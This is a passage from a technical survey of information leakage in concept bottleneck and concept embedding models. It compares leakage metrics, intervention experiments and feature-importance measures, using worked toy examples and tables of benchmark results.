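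| Measure | Pure version | Impure version |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| NIS (lower is better) | 66.25% | 72.36% |
| SAP (higher is better) | 48.74% | 48.83% |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| R⁴ (higher is better) | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The last four measures come from research on disentanglement, which tries to make each dimension follow a single factor in the data. Only DCI changed by a statistically significant amount, and the change was less than half a percentage point.

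The mutual information gap should fall to zero here, because it compares the two dimensions that contain the most information about each concept, and in the impure version every dimension contains all of it. It probably doesn't because of how the researchers estimated it. They used a histogram with 20 bins, so over a range from 0 to 1 each bin is 0.05 wide, just wide enough to hold all 16 intervals.

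The OIS also missed most of the code. In this dataset, one true label predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58. Perfect probes would have reached an AUC of 1, giving an OIS of about 75%. The measured 22.58% corresponds to a typical AUC of about 0.71, presumably because small probes struggle to learn intervals that are 0.003 wide. A low OIS therefore shows only that the probes used found little. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* reports that the OIS is nearly constant once the hidden layer has 32 units, but that result comes from a different dataset.

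### Full maps against pooled scores

The same paper's comparison of whitened maps with their pooled scores is the most direct test of whether a map leaks more than its score. The networks classify computer-generated pictures from dSprites, which show a white shape at varying positions, sizes and angles, and from 3dshapes, which show a coloured object in a room. A concept whitening layer with 64 channels produces the maps. The head pools them, apparently leaving several values per channel, and passes the result to dense layers. The head could therefore use some of the maps' layout, unlike the head in the MNIST experiment.

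Both the OIS and the NIS were higher for the full maps than for their max-pool means. The extra impurity most likely comes from other concepts. Poor learning of the channel's own concept is unlikely to explain it, because a map contains everything in its max-pool mean and should predict that concept at least as well. The experiment does not show how much of the extra impurity the head used.

The pooled scores were not pure either. Their OIS was at least as high as that of methods trained without concept labels, while ordinary CBMs with sigmoid outputs had the lowest. Some of this impurity may come from poor alignment rather than leakage, because whitening can only rotate the features learned for the task.

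### Mutual information: task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Parisini and colleagues base their two scores on mutual information. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a representation reveals about the task label than the true concept label does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)) / H(Y))

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the task label. A CTL of 0.1 means that the representation contains an extra tenth of the information needed to identify the label. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares pairs of representations:

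ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ) H(Cⱼ)))

For "is 1" and "is 2", the subtracted term is 0.048 / 0.650, or about 0.07. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs.

Despite its name, the ICL can rise when neither representation says anything about the other's concept. Take the code from the previous section, where the numbers x₊ + 0.3 z₊ and y₊ + 0.3 z₊ together reveal whether at least two of the three concepts are true, although the bottleneck has no dimension for z₊:

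| Measure | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OIS | 0 | Neither number helps to predict the other's concept |
| CTL | 0.31 | Each number contains 0.50 bits about the task, and its true label only 0.19 |
| ICL | 0.50 | The numbers share z₊, which is half of the information in each |

The OIS misses this leakage completely because z₊ is not among the named concepts.

Real concept scores are continuous, so Parisini and colleagues estimate the mutual information from distances between data points. For each example, their estimator finds the third-nearest neighbour using both variables together, then counts how many examples lie within that distance on each variable separately. The more strongly the variables are related, the fewer examples are close on one variable but far away on the other. An exact real number contains infinitely many bits, so the entropies in the ICL are less well defined for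 continuous values, and that score depends partly on the estimator.

Large representations cause a more serious problem because the estimates have a bias that depends on how many numbers the representation contains. Subtracting an estimate for a single label from an estimate for a vector would therefore mix leakage with bias. For vectors, Parisini and colleagues leave out this correction and compare the uncorrected information between models. A map of 49 values would have the same problem. The OIS can correct for true labels even with a map, but only as far as its probes can decode the map.

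### Do the scores predict what happens under intervention?

A leakage score is more useful if a high value indicates that correcting a concept may lower accuracy. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* compares two CBMs with similar accuracy on dSprites, one with sigmoid outputs and one with logits. Replacing randomly chosen concepts with their true values raised the accuracy of the sigmoid model and lowered that of the logit model, which had a higher OIS and NIS. Because the two models need different intervention procedures, the paper also compares two logit models that differ only in the size of the head. Corrections lowered the accuracy of the model with the smaller head, which again had the higher scores.

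In a larger test, Parisini and colleagues gave the true concepts to each model's head and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a reference head trained on true concepts. Both models in one pair on 3dshapes predicted the concepts and the task with an accuracy of 1.000. When given the true concepts, one model's head matched the reference head, while the other's accuracy was 0.674 lower. The CTL and ICL clearly distinguished the two models, but the OIS varied too much between repeated measurements to do so.

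They then trained soft and logit models with different concept-loss weights and correlated each leakage score with this drop in accuracy:

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy data, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Toy data, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
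| 3dshapes, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The CTL systematically outperforms the OIS, as Parisini and colleagues write. They say the same of the ICL, but its correlation is slightly lower than that of the OIS in three of the eight rows. The CTL accounts for about half of the variation between models on the bird data and about a quarter on the skin lesion data. The models within each row differ mainly in the concept-loss weight and the type of output, so the table shows that the CTL ranks these settings reasonably well, but it may be less reliable for comparing two models trained in the same way.

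They also object that the OIS is well above zero for hard models, which they regard as free of leakage. Its sensitivity to ordinary concept errors may explain part of this. Errors can have the opposite effect on the CTL by cancelling leakage. A dimension that loses 0.2 bits about the task through wrong predictions and gains 0.2 bits through leakage has a CTL of zero.

### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

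*CBM-Bench* adopts the CTL but not the ICL, OIS or NIS. It describes a bottleneck as one number per concept and defines the CTL on that predicted concept. If a model's head receives vectors or maps, the CTL applied this way would cover only part of the head's input.

The benchmark also has its own purity score, based on variation of information, which is the amount of information that each of two variables contains and the other lacks. The score doesn't correct for correlated labels. If black wings and black tails usually occur together, the score will fall even for two perfect dimensions, because both will match "black wings" fairly well.

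By the CTL, hard models had almost no leakage, and soft models had more but still little. On PartImageNet, a dataset with 40 concepts and 158 classes, a head trained on the true concepts classified only about 12% of the images correctly. The three hard models reached 9% to 10%, but the three soft models reached 71% to 75% with nearly the same concept accuracy (98% to 99%). The soft models' heads must have received a great deal of information that the true concept labels do not contain. This makes it hard to believe that accurate concept predictions kept the soft models' leakage low, as the benchmark's researchers suggest.

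Averaging over concepts can make such leakage look small. Identifying one of 158 equally common classes takes 7.3 bits. If each of the 40 dimensions leaked 0.1 bits, the CTL would be only 0.014, but together the dimensions could leak up to 4 bits, more than half of what is needed.

*Measuring What Matters* ranks models mainly by how useful they are to people who correct concepts. Its "Gain" is accuracy after corrections minus the accuracy of an ordinary network. "WorkSaved" is the share of cases the model handles without human help, minus the average share of concepts a person has to check. Leakage lowers these scores only if it makes corrections less effective. Each concept in this benchmark is a single probability, so the score the user sees is the same as the head's input.

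### Measuring the whole bottleneck at once

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid the averaging problem by treating all representations together:

leakage = I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

They train one classifier to predict the task from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the representations. The difference between the two classifiers' average losses is the estimate of leakage. In the example with x₊ and y₊, the true concepts leave an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the task. The two leaking numbers remove that uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. Concept errors can't cancel leakage in this estimate, because the second classifier also receives the true concepts.

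But the measure is always zero when the true concepts determine the task, since they leave no uncertainty to remove. The three concepts in the MNIST experiment determine the task, so the measure would be zero there, even though a probe recovered all three from every map.

To test the estimate, Makonnen and colleagues generated data in which some input features determine the concepts and the others can only contribute to leakage. Moving more features into the first group should reduce leakage, and the estimates did fall in nearly every configuration. They were most stable with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative. Negative estimates can occur when the classifier with the extra inputs overfits and does worse on new examples than the one without them.

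The experiment tested whether the estimates move in the right direction but did not test whether they give the correct number of bits. Its "predicted" concepts were also constructed directly, without training a CBM. Makonnen and colleagues trained joint CBMs on such data only in a preliminary experiment, in which leakage fell as the concept-loss weight rose.

### Concepts read from the wrong place

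None of these measures tests which part of the image a concept prediction depends on. Raman and colleagues could change a concept's predicted value by altering pixels outside the concept's own region, and they call the largest such change "locality leakage". They compared it with the probe-based scores on networks with three to seven layers, trained on pictures of two shapes. The OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the NIS between 0.41 and 0.47, which suggests almost no impurity, but locality leakage differed widely between the shallowest and deepest networks.

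The results are compatible because the OIS and NIS use ordinary pictures. A network can predict every shape correctly on those and still respond strongly to the wrong pixels in an altered picture.

When concepts are correlated, a predictor can even ignore the part of the image that shows its concept and remain accurate. Raman and colleagues bound the error in this case. Suppose ten other concepts each give a clue to "tail colour" in at least 30% of images, and each clue is right at least 95% of the time. A predictor that uses only those clues is wrong in at most 5% + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%, of images. The proof treats the clues as independent, which correlated concepts rarely are, so the bound is only a rough guide. But their bird model behaved similarly. In one photograph, covering the tail did not change its prediction of the tail's colour.

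*CBM-Bench* tests location separately. It calculates which pixels contributed to a concept's prediction and reports the share of this contribution that lies within the annotated region. The share depends heavily on the method used to attribute the prediction to pixels. For an ordinary CBM on the bird photographs, three methods gave 0.28, 0.65 and 0.22.

### Pure dimensions that the head ignores

A model can also get a good leakage score because its head does not need the concepts. Suppose a whitened network has seven channels that match their concepts perfectly, and a head that uses only the other 505 channels. The OIS, CTL and ICL of the seven named channels are all zero, yet these channels have no effect on the model's answers. Correcting a concept wouldn't expose the problem either, because the answer would stay the same and accuracy would not fall. Parisini and colleagues warn of this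 risk in models that add unassigned channels to make up for missing concepts.

The score can also miss leakage when it covers only part of the concept representation that the head uses. Parisini and colleagues found this in models that represent each concept by both a vector and a probability. With stronger concept supervision, the CTL and ICL of the probabilities fell, while the vectors the head received contained more information about other concepts.

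## Concept embeddings: the same gap between score and representation

Like an activation map, a vector can hold information that a single score leaves out. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) proposed networks (CEMs) that represent each concept as a vector but show the user one probability for each concept. They designed CEMs for datasets whose concepts leave out information the task needs. A bottleneck with extra dimensions not assigned to any concept can also hold that information, but they found that this kind of bottleneck responds poorly when a user corrects a concept.

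### Two vectors for each concept

A CEM processes an image in four steps:

1. A network turns the image into a list of features, h.
2. For each concept, two small layers turn h into two vectors, c⁺ and c⁻. The vector c⁺ should represent the concept when it is present, and c⁻ when it is absent.
3. A scoring function computes the probability that the concept is present from both vectors: p = sigmoid(w · [c⁺, c⁻] + b).
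4. The network mixes the vectors in proportion to this probability: ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

The head receives the mixed vector for each concept, while the user reads only the concept's score, p. If each vector has 16 numbers, the head of a bird model with 112 attributes receives 1,792 numbers and the user reads 112.

Training jointly minimizes a concept loss, which compares p with the true label, and a task loss, which acts on the mixed vectors. Since p depends on a single weighted sum of the 32 numbers in c⁺ and c⁻, these numbers can vary in 31 of 32 independent directions without changing the concept loss. For a 7 by 7 map scored by its average, the number of free directions was 48 of 49.

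Here is an invented CEM whose vectors have three numbers. The first number is 1 in c⁺ and 0 in c⁻. The second is the network's evidence for black wings, which alone determines p. The third is a code for the beak, 1 if it is pointed and 0 if it is blunt. Both birds have black wings that the network has missed:

| Bird | c⁺ | c⁻ | p | Head receives | After a user sets p to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
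| Pointed beak | (1, −2.2, 1) | (0, −2.2, 1) | 0.1 | (0.1, −2.2, 1) | (1, −2.2, 1) |
| Blunt beak | (1, −2.2, 0) | (0, −2.2, 0) | 0.1 | (0.1, −2.2, 0) | (1, −2.2, 0) |

The user reads 0.1 for both birds, but even a linear head can tell their beaks apart.

### What a correction replaces

In a CBM with one number per concept, a correction overwrites the whole representation, including anything that has leaked into it. In a CEM, a correction only changes p, so the head receives c⁺ or c⁻ in place of the mixture. Both vectors come from the image, so the beak code in the table survives the correction, as does the mistaken evidence against black wings. A head that relied on that evidence would not respond to the correction. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replace randomly chosen probabilities with the true labels during training.

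Even if a user corrects all 112 attributes, the head still receives 112 vectors that depend on the photograph. Two birds with identical attributes can therefore get different species predictions. Corrections do not destroy the leaked information, which Espinosa Zarlenga later considered an advantage of CEMs.

Some information does disappear, however. *Measuring What Matters* tests this with pictures of fictional robots, which a model sorts into two types using concepts such as antennae and knees. One experiment replaced the model's concept probabilities with the same values rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding 0.7 to 1, for example, removes c⁻ from the mixture but leaves the predicted concept unchanged. The CEM's accuracy on the affected robots still fell by 16.4 percentage points, whereas using true labels raised it by 18.0 points. The experiment intervened only on robots whose predicted type was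 likely to change, so the effect over all robots would be smaller.

*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProbCBM, which represents a concept by a normal distribution over vectors. The distribution is wider when the image is ambiguous, so the user also learns how uncertain the prediction is. Two learned anchor points in the same space represent "present" and "absent".

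Correcting a concept in a ProbCBM replaces the concept's vector with one of these anchors. The anchors are the same for every image, so the correction erases any information about the image that the vector contained. Espinosa Zarlenga groups ProbCBMs with CEMs as models whose corrections preserve leaked information, but this seems true only of the vectors the user has not corrected.

Corrections can also have almost no effect on a ProbCBM. The robot pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the network could not recognise knees in them. Because training fits the anchors to the network's concept predictions, the two anchors for knees were nearly identical. Correcting the prediction to show that a robot has knees therefore barely changes what the head receives.

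### What the vectors contain

Parisini and colleagues looked for leakage in CEMs on their toy data, dSprites, 3dshapes, the bird photographs and the skin lesions. They used vectors of 16 numbers, trained each model on five splits of the data, and varied both the concept-loss weight and the probability of a random correction during training, the latter from 0 to 0.75. They estimated how much each mixed vector reveals about the task and about the other concepts.

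Task accuracy was higher in models whose vectors contained more information about the task, but it did not correlate with concept accuracy. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs have task leakage whatever the hyperparameters. No experiment can cover every setting, but there is good reason to expect this because the loss does not penalise extra information in the mixed vector.

In plain CBMs, a larger concept-loss weight usually reduces leakage between concepts. In CEMs, however, a larger weight or more frequent corrections made each vector more informative about the other concepts as well as its own. Parisini and colleagues found no setting that improved concept learning while reducing this leakage. Checking only the probabilities p would miss this increase, because their leakage scores fell.

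These estimates don't correct for correlated labels, so part of the increase may be legitimate. But correlation can't explain an increase on dSprites or 3dshapes, because the concepts in the versions used here were independent.

Random corrections during training can create another form of task leakage, which Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage. When training corrects "black wings" for a crow, the head receives c⁺. The network can then lower its loss by putting more information about the species into c⁺ than into c⁻. For a bird without black wings, it can lower its loss by putting more into c⁻. At test time, a correct intervention improves the prediction partly because it selects the more informative vector.

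This effect appeared on the toy and bird data, but not on the other three datasets. Because of it, a CEM's good response to corrections is weaker evidence that the model uses its concepts as intended. Some CEMs with severe leakage were no less accurate than the reference head when given all the true concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected vectors to preserve more information about the input than single numbers do, and saw this as an advantage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats it as a weakness, noting that the information about the input in a CEM's concepts increases without any compression.

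Almudévar and colleagues measured the difference by leaving some known factors out of the concept set. They then estimated what percentage of the uncertainty about these factors the representations remove, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The omitted factors in this table are relevant to the task:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Plain CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 |
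| 3dshapes | 45.5 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 27.2 |
| Bird photographs | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AwA2 (animal photographs) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The CEM retained clearly more information than the plain CBM on MPI3D and CIFAR-10, and about the same amount on the other three datasets. It also retained about twice as much information as the plain CBM about factors irrelevant to the task, such as an object's vertical position in MPI3D. The task loss doesn't reward keeping that information, but nothing in training removes it.

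### What the extra numbers buy

Vectors are most useful when the concept set is incomplete. *Measuring What Matters* compares two sets of concepts for the robots. The "oracle" set has seven concepts, including whether the feet are pointed or flat. The "discovered" set imitates annotators who have seen only some of the robots. It replaces the foot concept with six specific foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots have a shape that is not among them. These are the accuracies, averaged over ten training runs:

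| Model | Oracle, no corrections | Oracle, all corrected | Discovered, no corrections | Discovered, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |

("All corrected" means that the user corrected every concept for the robots whose predicted type was likely to change.)

Before any corrections, both vector models beat the plain CBM by more than eight points with the discovered concepts, but by little or nothing with the oracle concepts. After corrections with the oracle concepts, the plain CBM was the most accurate of the three. With only the discovered concepts, none of them outperformed an ordinary network, which reached 88%.

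The same benchmark reports leakage scores for models trained on the discovered concepts:

| Score | Plain CBM | CEM | ProbCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL (task leakage) | 0.0523 | 0.0982 | 0.1084 |
| ICL (inter-concept leakage) | 0.0124 | 0.0240 | 0.0414 |

The vector models have about twice the task leakage of the plain CBM. Each value comes from a single training run, so the small gap between the CEM and the ProbCBM may be noise. The scores may also cover only the probabilities, not the vectors. A partial score can be misleading. The benchmark's fourth model, an energy-based CBM, has a CTL of just 0.0017, but it predicts the robot's type directly from the image until a user intervenes.

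For robots with an unfamiliar foot shape, all six foot concepts are false, so the true labels don't distinguish pointed feet from flat ones. A probe trained on the CEM's foot vectors for such robots recovered this distinction with 99% accuracy. When the probe was trained only on robots with familiar feet, as the CEM's head had been, its accuracy on unfamiliar feet ranged from 30% to 90% over four training runs. The CEM correctly classified about 90% of the robots with familiar feet and 71% to 83% of the others. The vectors contained the missing concept, but mostly in a form the head had not learned to use.

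Parisini and colleagues point out that a CEM's task accuracy on the bird photographs barely changes when up to 90% of the concepts are missing from training. That is useful if the aim is accuracy, but it also suggests that the named concepts contribute little to the predictions.

A plain CBM, which represents each concept as a single number, can match the accuracy of a CEM, which uses vectors, even when concepts are missing. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments, the two were within one percentage point of each other on all five datasets. On MPI3D, the plain CBM's numbers leaked enough information for it to reach 99.9%, while models that pass on little beyond the concepts reached about 25%.

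### Vectors compared with maps

Each extra value in an activation map corresponds to a location in the image. A user can overlay a "black wings" map on the photograph and see that it responds to the bird's head, although this does not reveal everything the map encodes. The 16 numbers in a concept vector do not correspond to locations, and training does not assign a meaning to any of them. To find out what they encode, a researcher has to guess what information they might contain and test for it, for example with a probe.

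A pooled score is a function of the map, so the map contains all the information in the score. In a CEM, however, the mixed vector may not contain all the information in p, because the model computes p from c⁺ and c⁻ before mixing them. The head could then receive less information than the user about whether the concept is present, but more about everything else.

Vectors do make it easier to correct a concept. A CEM already has a vector for each state of a concept, but in a whitened network it isn't obvious which feature map should be inserted to represent "black wings present". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left concept whitening out of their comparison for this reason.

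## Reading feature importance from concept dimensions

An importance score describes a bottleneck dimension, but users read it as describing the concept the dimension is named after. If "black wings" ranks first, they conclude that the model bases its prediction on the wings. This is true only if the head relies on that dimension and the information it uses from the dimension is about the wings. Common importance measures test only the first condition.

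### What weights, attributions and shuffling measure

The simplest measure of a dimension's importance in a linear head is its weight, which is how much the output changes when the dimension's value rises by one and the others stay the same. With Integrated Gradients, a dimension's credit for a single prediction in a linear head is its weight times the difference between its value and a chosen baseline. A permutation score measures how much worse the predictions become when a dimension's values are shuffled between images, so it works with any head.

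The toy task of Mahinpei and colleagues shows that leakage can distort such readings. The answer there is yes if at least two of the independent concepts x₊, y₊ and z₊ are true, so all three should come out equally important. But the trained head made x₊ look more important than it is in the true rule. Mahinpei and colleagues give no figures for this, so here is an invented code that would have the same effect. The three bottleneck numbers are:

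first = x₊ + 0.5 y₊

second = y₊

third = z₊

Each number still ranks its own concept perfectly. The head computes first + 0.5 × second + third, which equals x₊ + y₊ + z₊, and answers yes if the total is at least 1.5. It is always right. These are the importance readings for the code, and for a model with three pure numbers:

| Measure | Model | x₊ | y₊ | z₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Pure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
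| Weight | Leaky | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Credit when only x₊ and y₊ are true (baseline 0) | Pure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit when only x₊ and y₊ are true (baseline 0) | Leaky | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Errors after shuffling | Pure | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Errors after shuffling | Leaky | 31% | 12.5% | 25% |

Every measure ranks x₊ above y₊ in the leaky model, although the two concepts matter equally. The measures are correct about the head, which does rely more on the first number than on the second. But the first number contains information besides x₊, so its importance can't be attributed to x₊ alone.

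The measures also differ from each other. By weight, x₊ and z₊ look equally important, and only the importance of y₊ looks wrong. Shuffling also gets y₊ wrong, and it ranks x₊ above z₊ because shuffling the first number destroys its copy of y₊ along with x₊.

Designers often choose a linear head because its weights are easy to read. But a head that is too simple for the task encourages leakage, and its weights then apply to concept dimensions that no longer match their names. Parisini and colleagues warn that this leakage may partly cancel the benefit of readable weights.

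### The importance score of concept whitening

A whitened network usually has no single weight per concept. In ResNet18, the convolution after layer 16 applies nine weights to each channel in each of its 512 filters, or 4,608 weights per channel. Chen and colleagues therefore use a permutation score, which they call concept importance:

CIⱼ = (loss with axis j shuffled between images) / (original loss)

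A value of 1 means shuffling the axis makes no difference. They compute the score on test images to avoid rewarding overfitting. They measure a concept's importance to the whole classifier with the ordinary classification loss. For its importance to one class, such as "bedroom", they use a loss that depends only on the probability of that class and balances images in the class against images outside it.

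On Places365, they applied the class version at layer 16 to scene classes with an obvious connection to one of the concepts. "Airplane" scored far higher than the other concepts for "airfield", while concepts unrelated to a class scored close to 1, as "airplane" did for "bedroom". This pattern is sensible, and its absence would be worrying, but it doesn't establish that the network recognises airfields by their airplanes.

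When an axis produces an activation map, shuffling that axis removes all the information the map contains about the image. Chen and colleagues followed a photograph of a sunset through the layers and found that its rank on the "airplane" axis rose in the later ones. They suggest that the network may use the sky to detect airplanes. Airfield photographs usually include a lot of open sky, so a high "airplane" score for an airfield class could partly reflect the sky. They also found that the "umbrella" axis responded to tents and the "bench" axis to wooden slats when the scene photographs contained no umbrellas or benches. A high "umbrella" score for a campsite class might therefore mean that the network had detected tents.

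They also used the score on a network that predicts whether a skin lesion is malignant. The "age under 20" axis scored about 1. The "size at least 10 mm" axis scored near the third quartile of the 512 axes, so roughly 128 axes were more important. This result is plausible because doctors consider size when they examine lesions.

The most important axis, the 76th, had no assigned concept. In the images that activated it most, the regions that mattered were mainly at the lesion borders. An irregular border is a stronger warning sign of melanoma than size, so Chen and colleagues propose adding it as a concept, which would first require a doctor to label the images. This seems a good use of the score, because it identifies an important axis without assuming what the axis means. The result also shows that the two named axes cover little of what the network uses to make predictions.

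### Two perfect heads with opposite rankings

The earlier two-channel example shows the problem precisely. Channel A's mean equals c1, its left-right contrast reveals c2, and channel B equals c2 everywhere. If the task label is y = c2, c1 is irrelevant, and two different heads can classify every image correctly. One averages channel B and predicts yes if the average is above 0.5. The other subtracts A's right column from its left and predicts yes if the result is positive.

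If the heads were also completely certain, the original loss would be zero and CIⱼ would be undefined. Suppose instead that each head gives its answer a probability of 90%. The loss is then 0.105, and it rises to 1.204 when shuffling makes half of the answers wrong:

| Head | CI of channel A ("c1") | CI of channel B ("c2") |
|---|---|---|
| Averages B | 1 | 11.4 |
| Subtracts A's right column from its left | 11.4 | 1 |

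The two networks have the same encoder, concept scores and answers. Yet a user would conclude that the first relies only on c2 and the second only on c1, even though the task can't be predicted from c1. Checking purity first wouldn't help, because A's mean predicts c1 perfectly and c2 no better than chance.

For the second head, the other measures can make channel A appear either irrelevant or the only channel that matters, depending on how a user combines the values. The head's weights on channel A are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, which sum to zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives A a total credit of +1 on images with c2 = 1 and −1 on the rest. Over all images, the average credit is zero, but the average absolute credit is 1.

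The size of CIⱼ also depends on the head's confidence. If each head assigns 99% probability to its answer, the value rises from 11.4 to 230, even though the answers and the source of the information are the same. The score is therefore better for comparing axes within a network than for comparing networks.

### Errors that occur without leakage

A surprising importance score isn't proof of leakage. Three other causes can produce one even when every dimension is pure.

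Suppose three dimensions all represent c2 perfectly and the head takes a majority vote. Shuffling any one of them changes no predictions, so each has a CI of 1, although together they determine every prediction. Leakage can also create such copies. Parisini and colleagues suggest that inter-concept leakage gives the head another way to recover a concept that the model has predicted badly, which would make the concept's own dimension look less important. A CI of about 1 for "age under 20" therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores age, since other dimensions may contain the same information.

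In a linear head, redundancy among concepts can make their ranking by weight arbitrary. If a network computes only two features, a and b, and three concept numbers equal a, b and a + b, then a head with weights 1, 1 and 0 gives exactly the same output as a head with weights 0, 0 and 1. The third concept can therefore rank last or first, depending on which head is used.

This can happen on a large scale in post-hoc CBMs, which add a concept layer to a network that has already finished training. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study the extreme case of concepts with random coefficients. They assume that the network's features vary in only m directions and that its original classifier is linear. Given at least m random concepts, a head can then reconstruct the features and reproduce the original predictions exactly. If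 the concept scores are themselves linear in the features, this head is linear, with the weights:

W U (PU)⁺

W contains the original classifier's weights, the columns of U are the m directions, each row of P defines one random concept, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. The pseudoinverse depends on every row of P, so replacing one concept can change the weights of all the others. With more than m concepts, as in the example with a and b, many sets of weights also give identical predictions.

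As with the MNIST weights, a dimension whose values vary more needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance makes linear weights comparable. Shuffling doesn't require rescaling because it measures the combined effect of the weight and the value.

Feature importance is harder to interpret when concepts are correlated. If 95% of the birds in a dataset have wings and tails that are either both black or both not black, a head can use the tail in place of the wings and usually be right. Small differences between training runs may determine which concept gets the larger weight. Shuffling a concept's values also produces combinations that are rare in the data, such as black wings on birds with white tails. The loss may rise because the head was trained on few such combinations, which increases the apparent importance of both concepts.

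A dimension can also consistently represent the wrong thing. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe automatic labelling that always marks "sky" and "clouds" together. A model that learns from these labels can't distinguish the two, so a weight on "clouds" may really be a weight on sky. They stress that such errors can occur without any leakage.

A researcher who blames leakage for a misleading importance score has to show that the head used information that the concept's true label doesn't contain.

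### Testing what the head uses

A probe can show that channel A contains c2, and a permutation score can show that the head relies on channel A. Even together, these results don't show that the head gets c2 from channel A, because it might use the channel only for c1. To find out, a researcher needs to remove one kind of information from the channel and keep the rest.

One test for leakage is to replace each map with one that has the same score but no other information about the image. If the score is the mean, this could be a flat map in which every value equals the mean. If accuracy falls, the head was using information that the user couldn't see. But real maps are never flat, so the head may do badly simply because a flat map is unlike its training data. The average of many real maps with the same score would probably be more realistic.

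A researcher can shuffle a channel's maps only among images with the same score on that channel. Every map is then real and each image keeps its score, so any rise in the loss must come from the rest of the map. Because real scores are continuous, the researcher has to group similar scores, and if the groups are wide, some of the rise will come from changes in the score itself.

Changing the concept means altering its score while leaving everything else in the map as it was. If the score is the mean, adding the same amount to every value does this. When the concept matters to the task, a head that uses it should change its answer.

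The table applies these tests to the two heads from the example. The last column adds a head that uses channel A as intended, on a task where y = c1:

| Change to channel A | Task c2, head averages B | Task c2, head uses A's contrast | Task c1, head averages A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffle between all images | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Flatten to the mean | 100% | 50% | 100% |
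| Shuffle between images with the same mean | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Switch the mean to its other value | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Ordinary shuffling doesn't distinguish the last two heads, since both depend completely on channel A. In the other tests, the head in the third column loses its accuracy when the layout of the map is removed and doesn't respond when c1 changes, while the head in the last column keeps its accuracy and does respond to c1.

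If a concept is a single number, shuffling it between images with the same score changes nothing, so a researcher can shuffle between images with the same *true label* instead. In the leaky toy code, this keeps x₊ in the first number but replaces its copy of y₊ with one from another image. The head then gets 12.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 31% when the shuffle covers all images. If the numbers were pure, it would make no errors. This test isolates leakage less well in a real encoder, because the shuffle also moves the encoder's ordinary mistakes between images.

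Interventions are the most common test of this kind for concepts represented by single numbers. Parisini and colleagues conclude that leakage has occurred if correcting concepts lowers accuracy, but say that leakage may still be present if accuracy rises. The first conclusion seems too strong when a user corrects only some concepts. Correcting "black wings" while "black tail" remains wrong can give the head a combination that was rare in training, and its accuracy could then fall without any leakage.

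### A leaky model with sensible weights

Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that leakage makes a model less interpretable by the measures researchers normally use, and tests this by comparing weights. The experiment uses the bird photographs with only 7 of the 28 attribute groups, which leaves 22 concepts. The leaky model is a hybrid CBM. Its linear head receives one number for each concept and 500 more with no assigned meaning, and its training penalizes wrong task predictions made after all the concepts have been corrected. The comparison model is an independently trained CBM, which has very little leakage.

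The two models predict the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7% for the hybrid model and 93.9% for the independent one. But the hybrid model identifies 73.3% of the birds, and the independent model only 47.6%. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five bottleneck numbers with the top weights in each head and counted how many appeared on both lists:

| Compared with an independent model | Average overlap in the top five |
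|---|---|
| Another independent model with a different random seed | 4.45 |
| Hybrid model trained with the additional penalty | 4.31 |
| Hybrid model trained without it | 2.01 |

The hybrid model with the penalty agrees with the independent model almost as well as a second independent model does. Choosing five of its 522 numbers at random would give an average overlap of about 0.05. The overlaps also stay close for lists of other lengths, until the lists are so long that random choices would overlap just as much. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why, if we call the independent model interpretable, we shouldn't call the hybrid one interpretable too.

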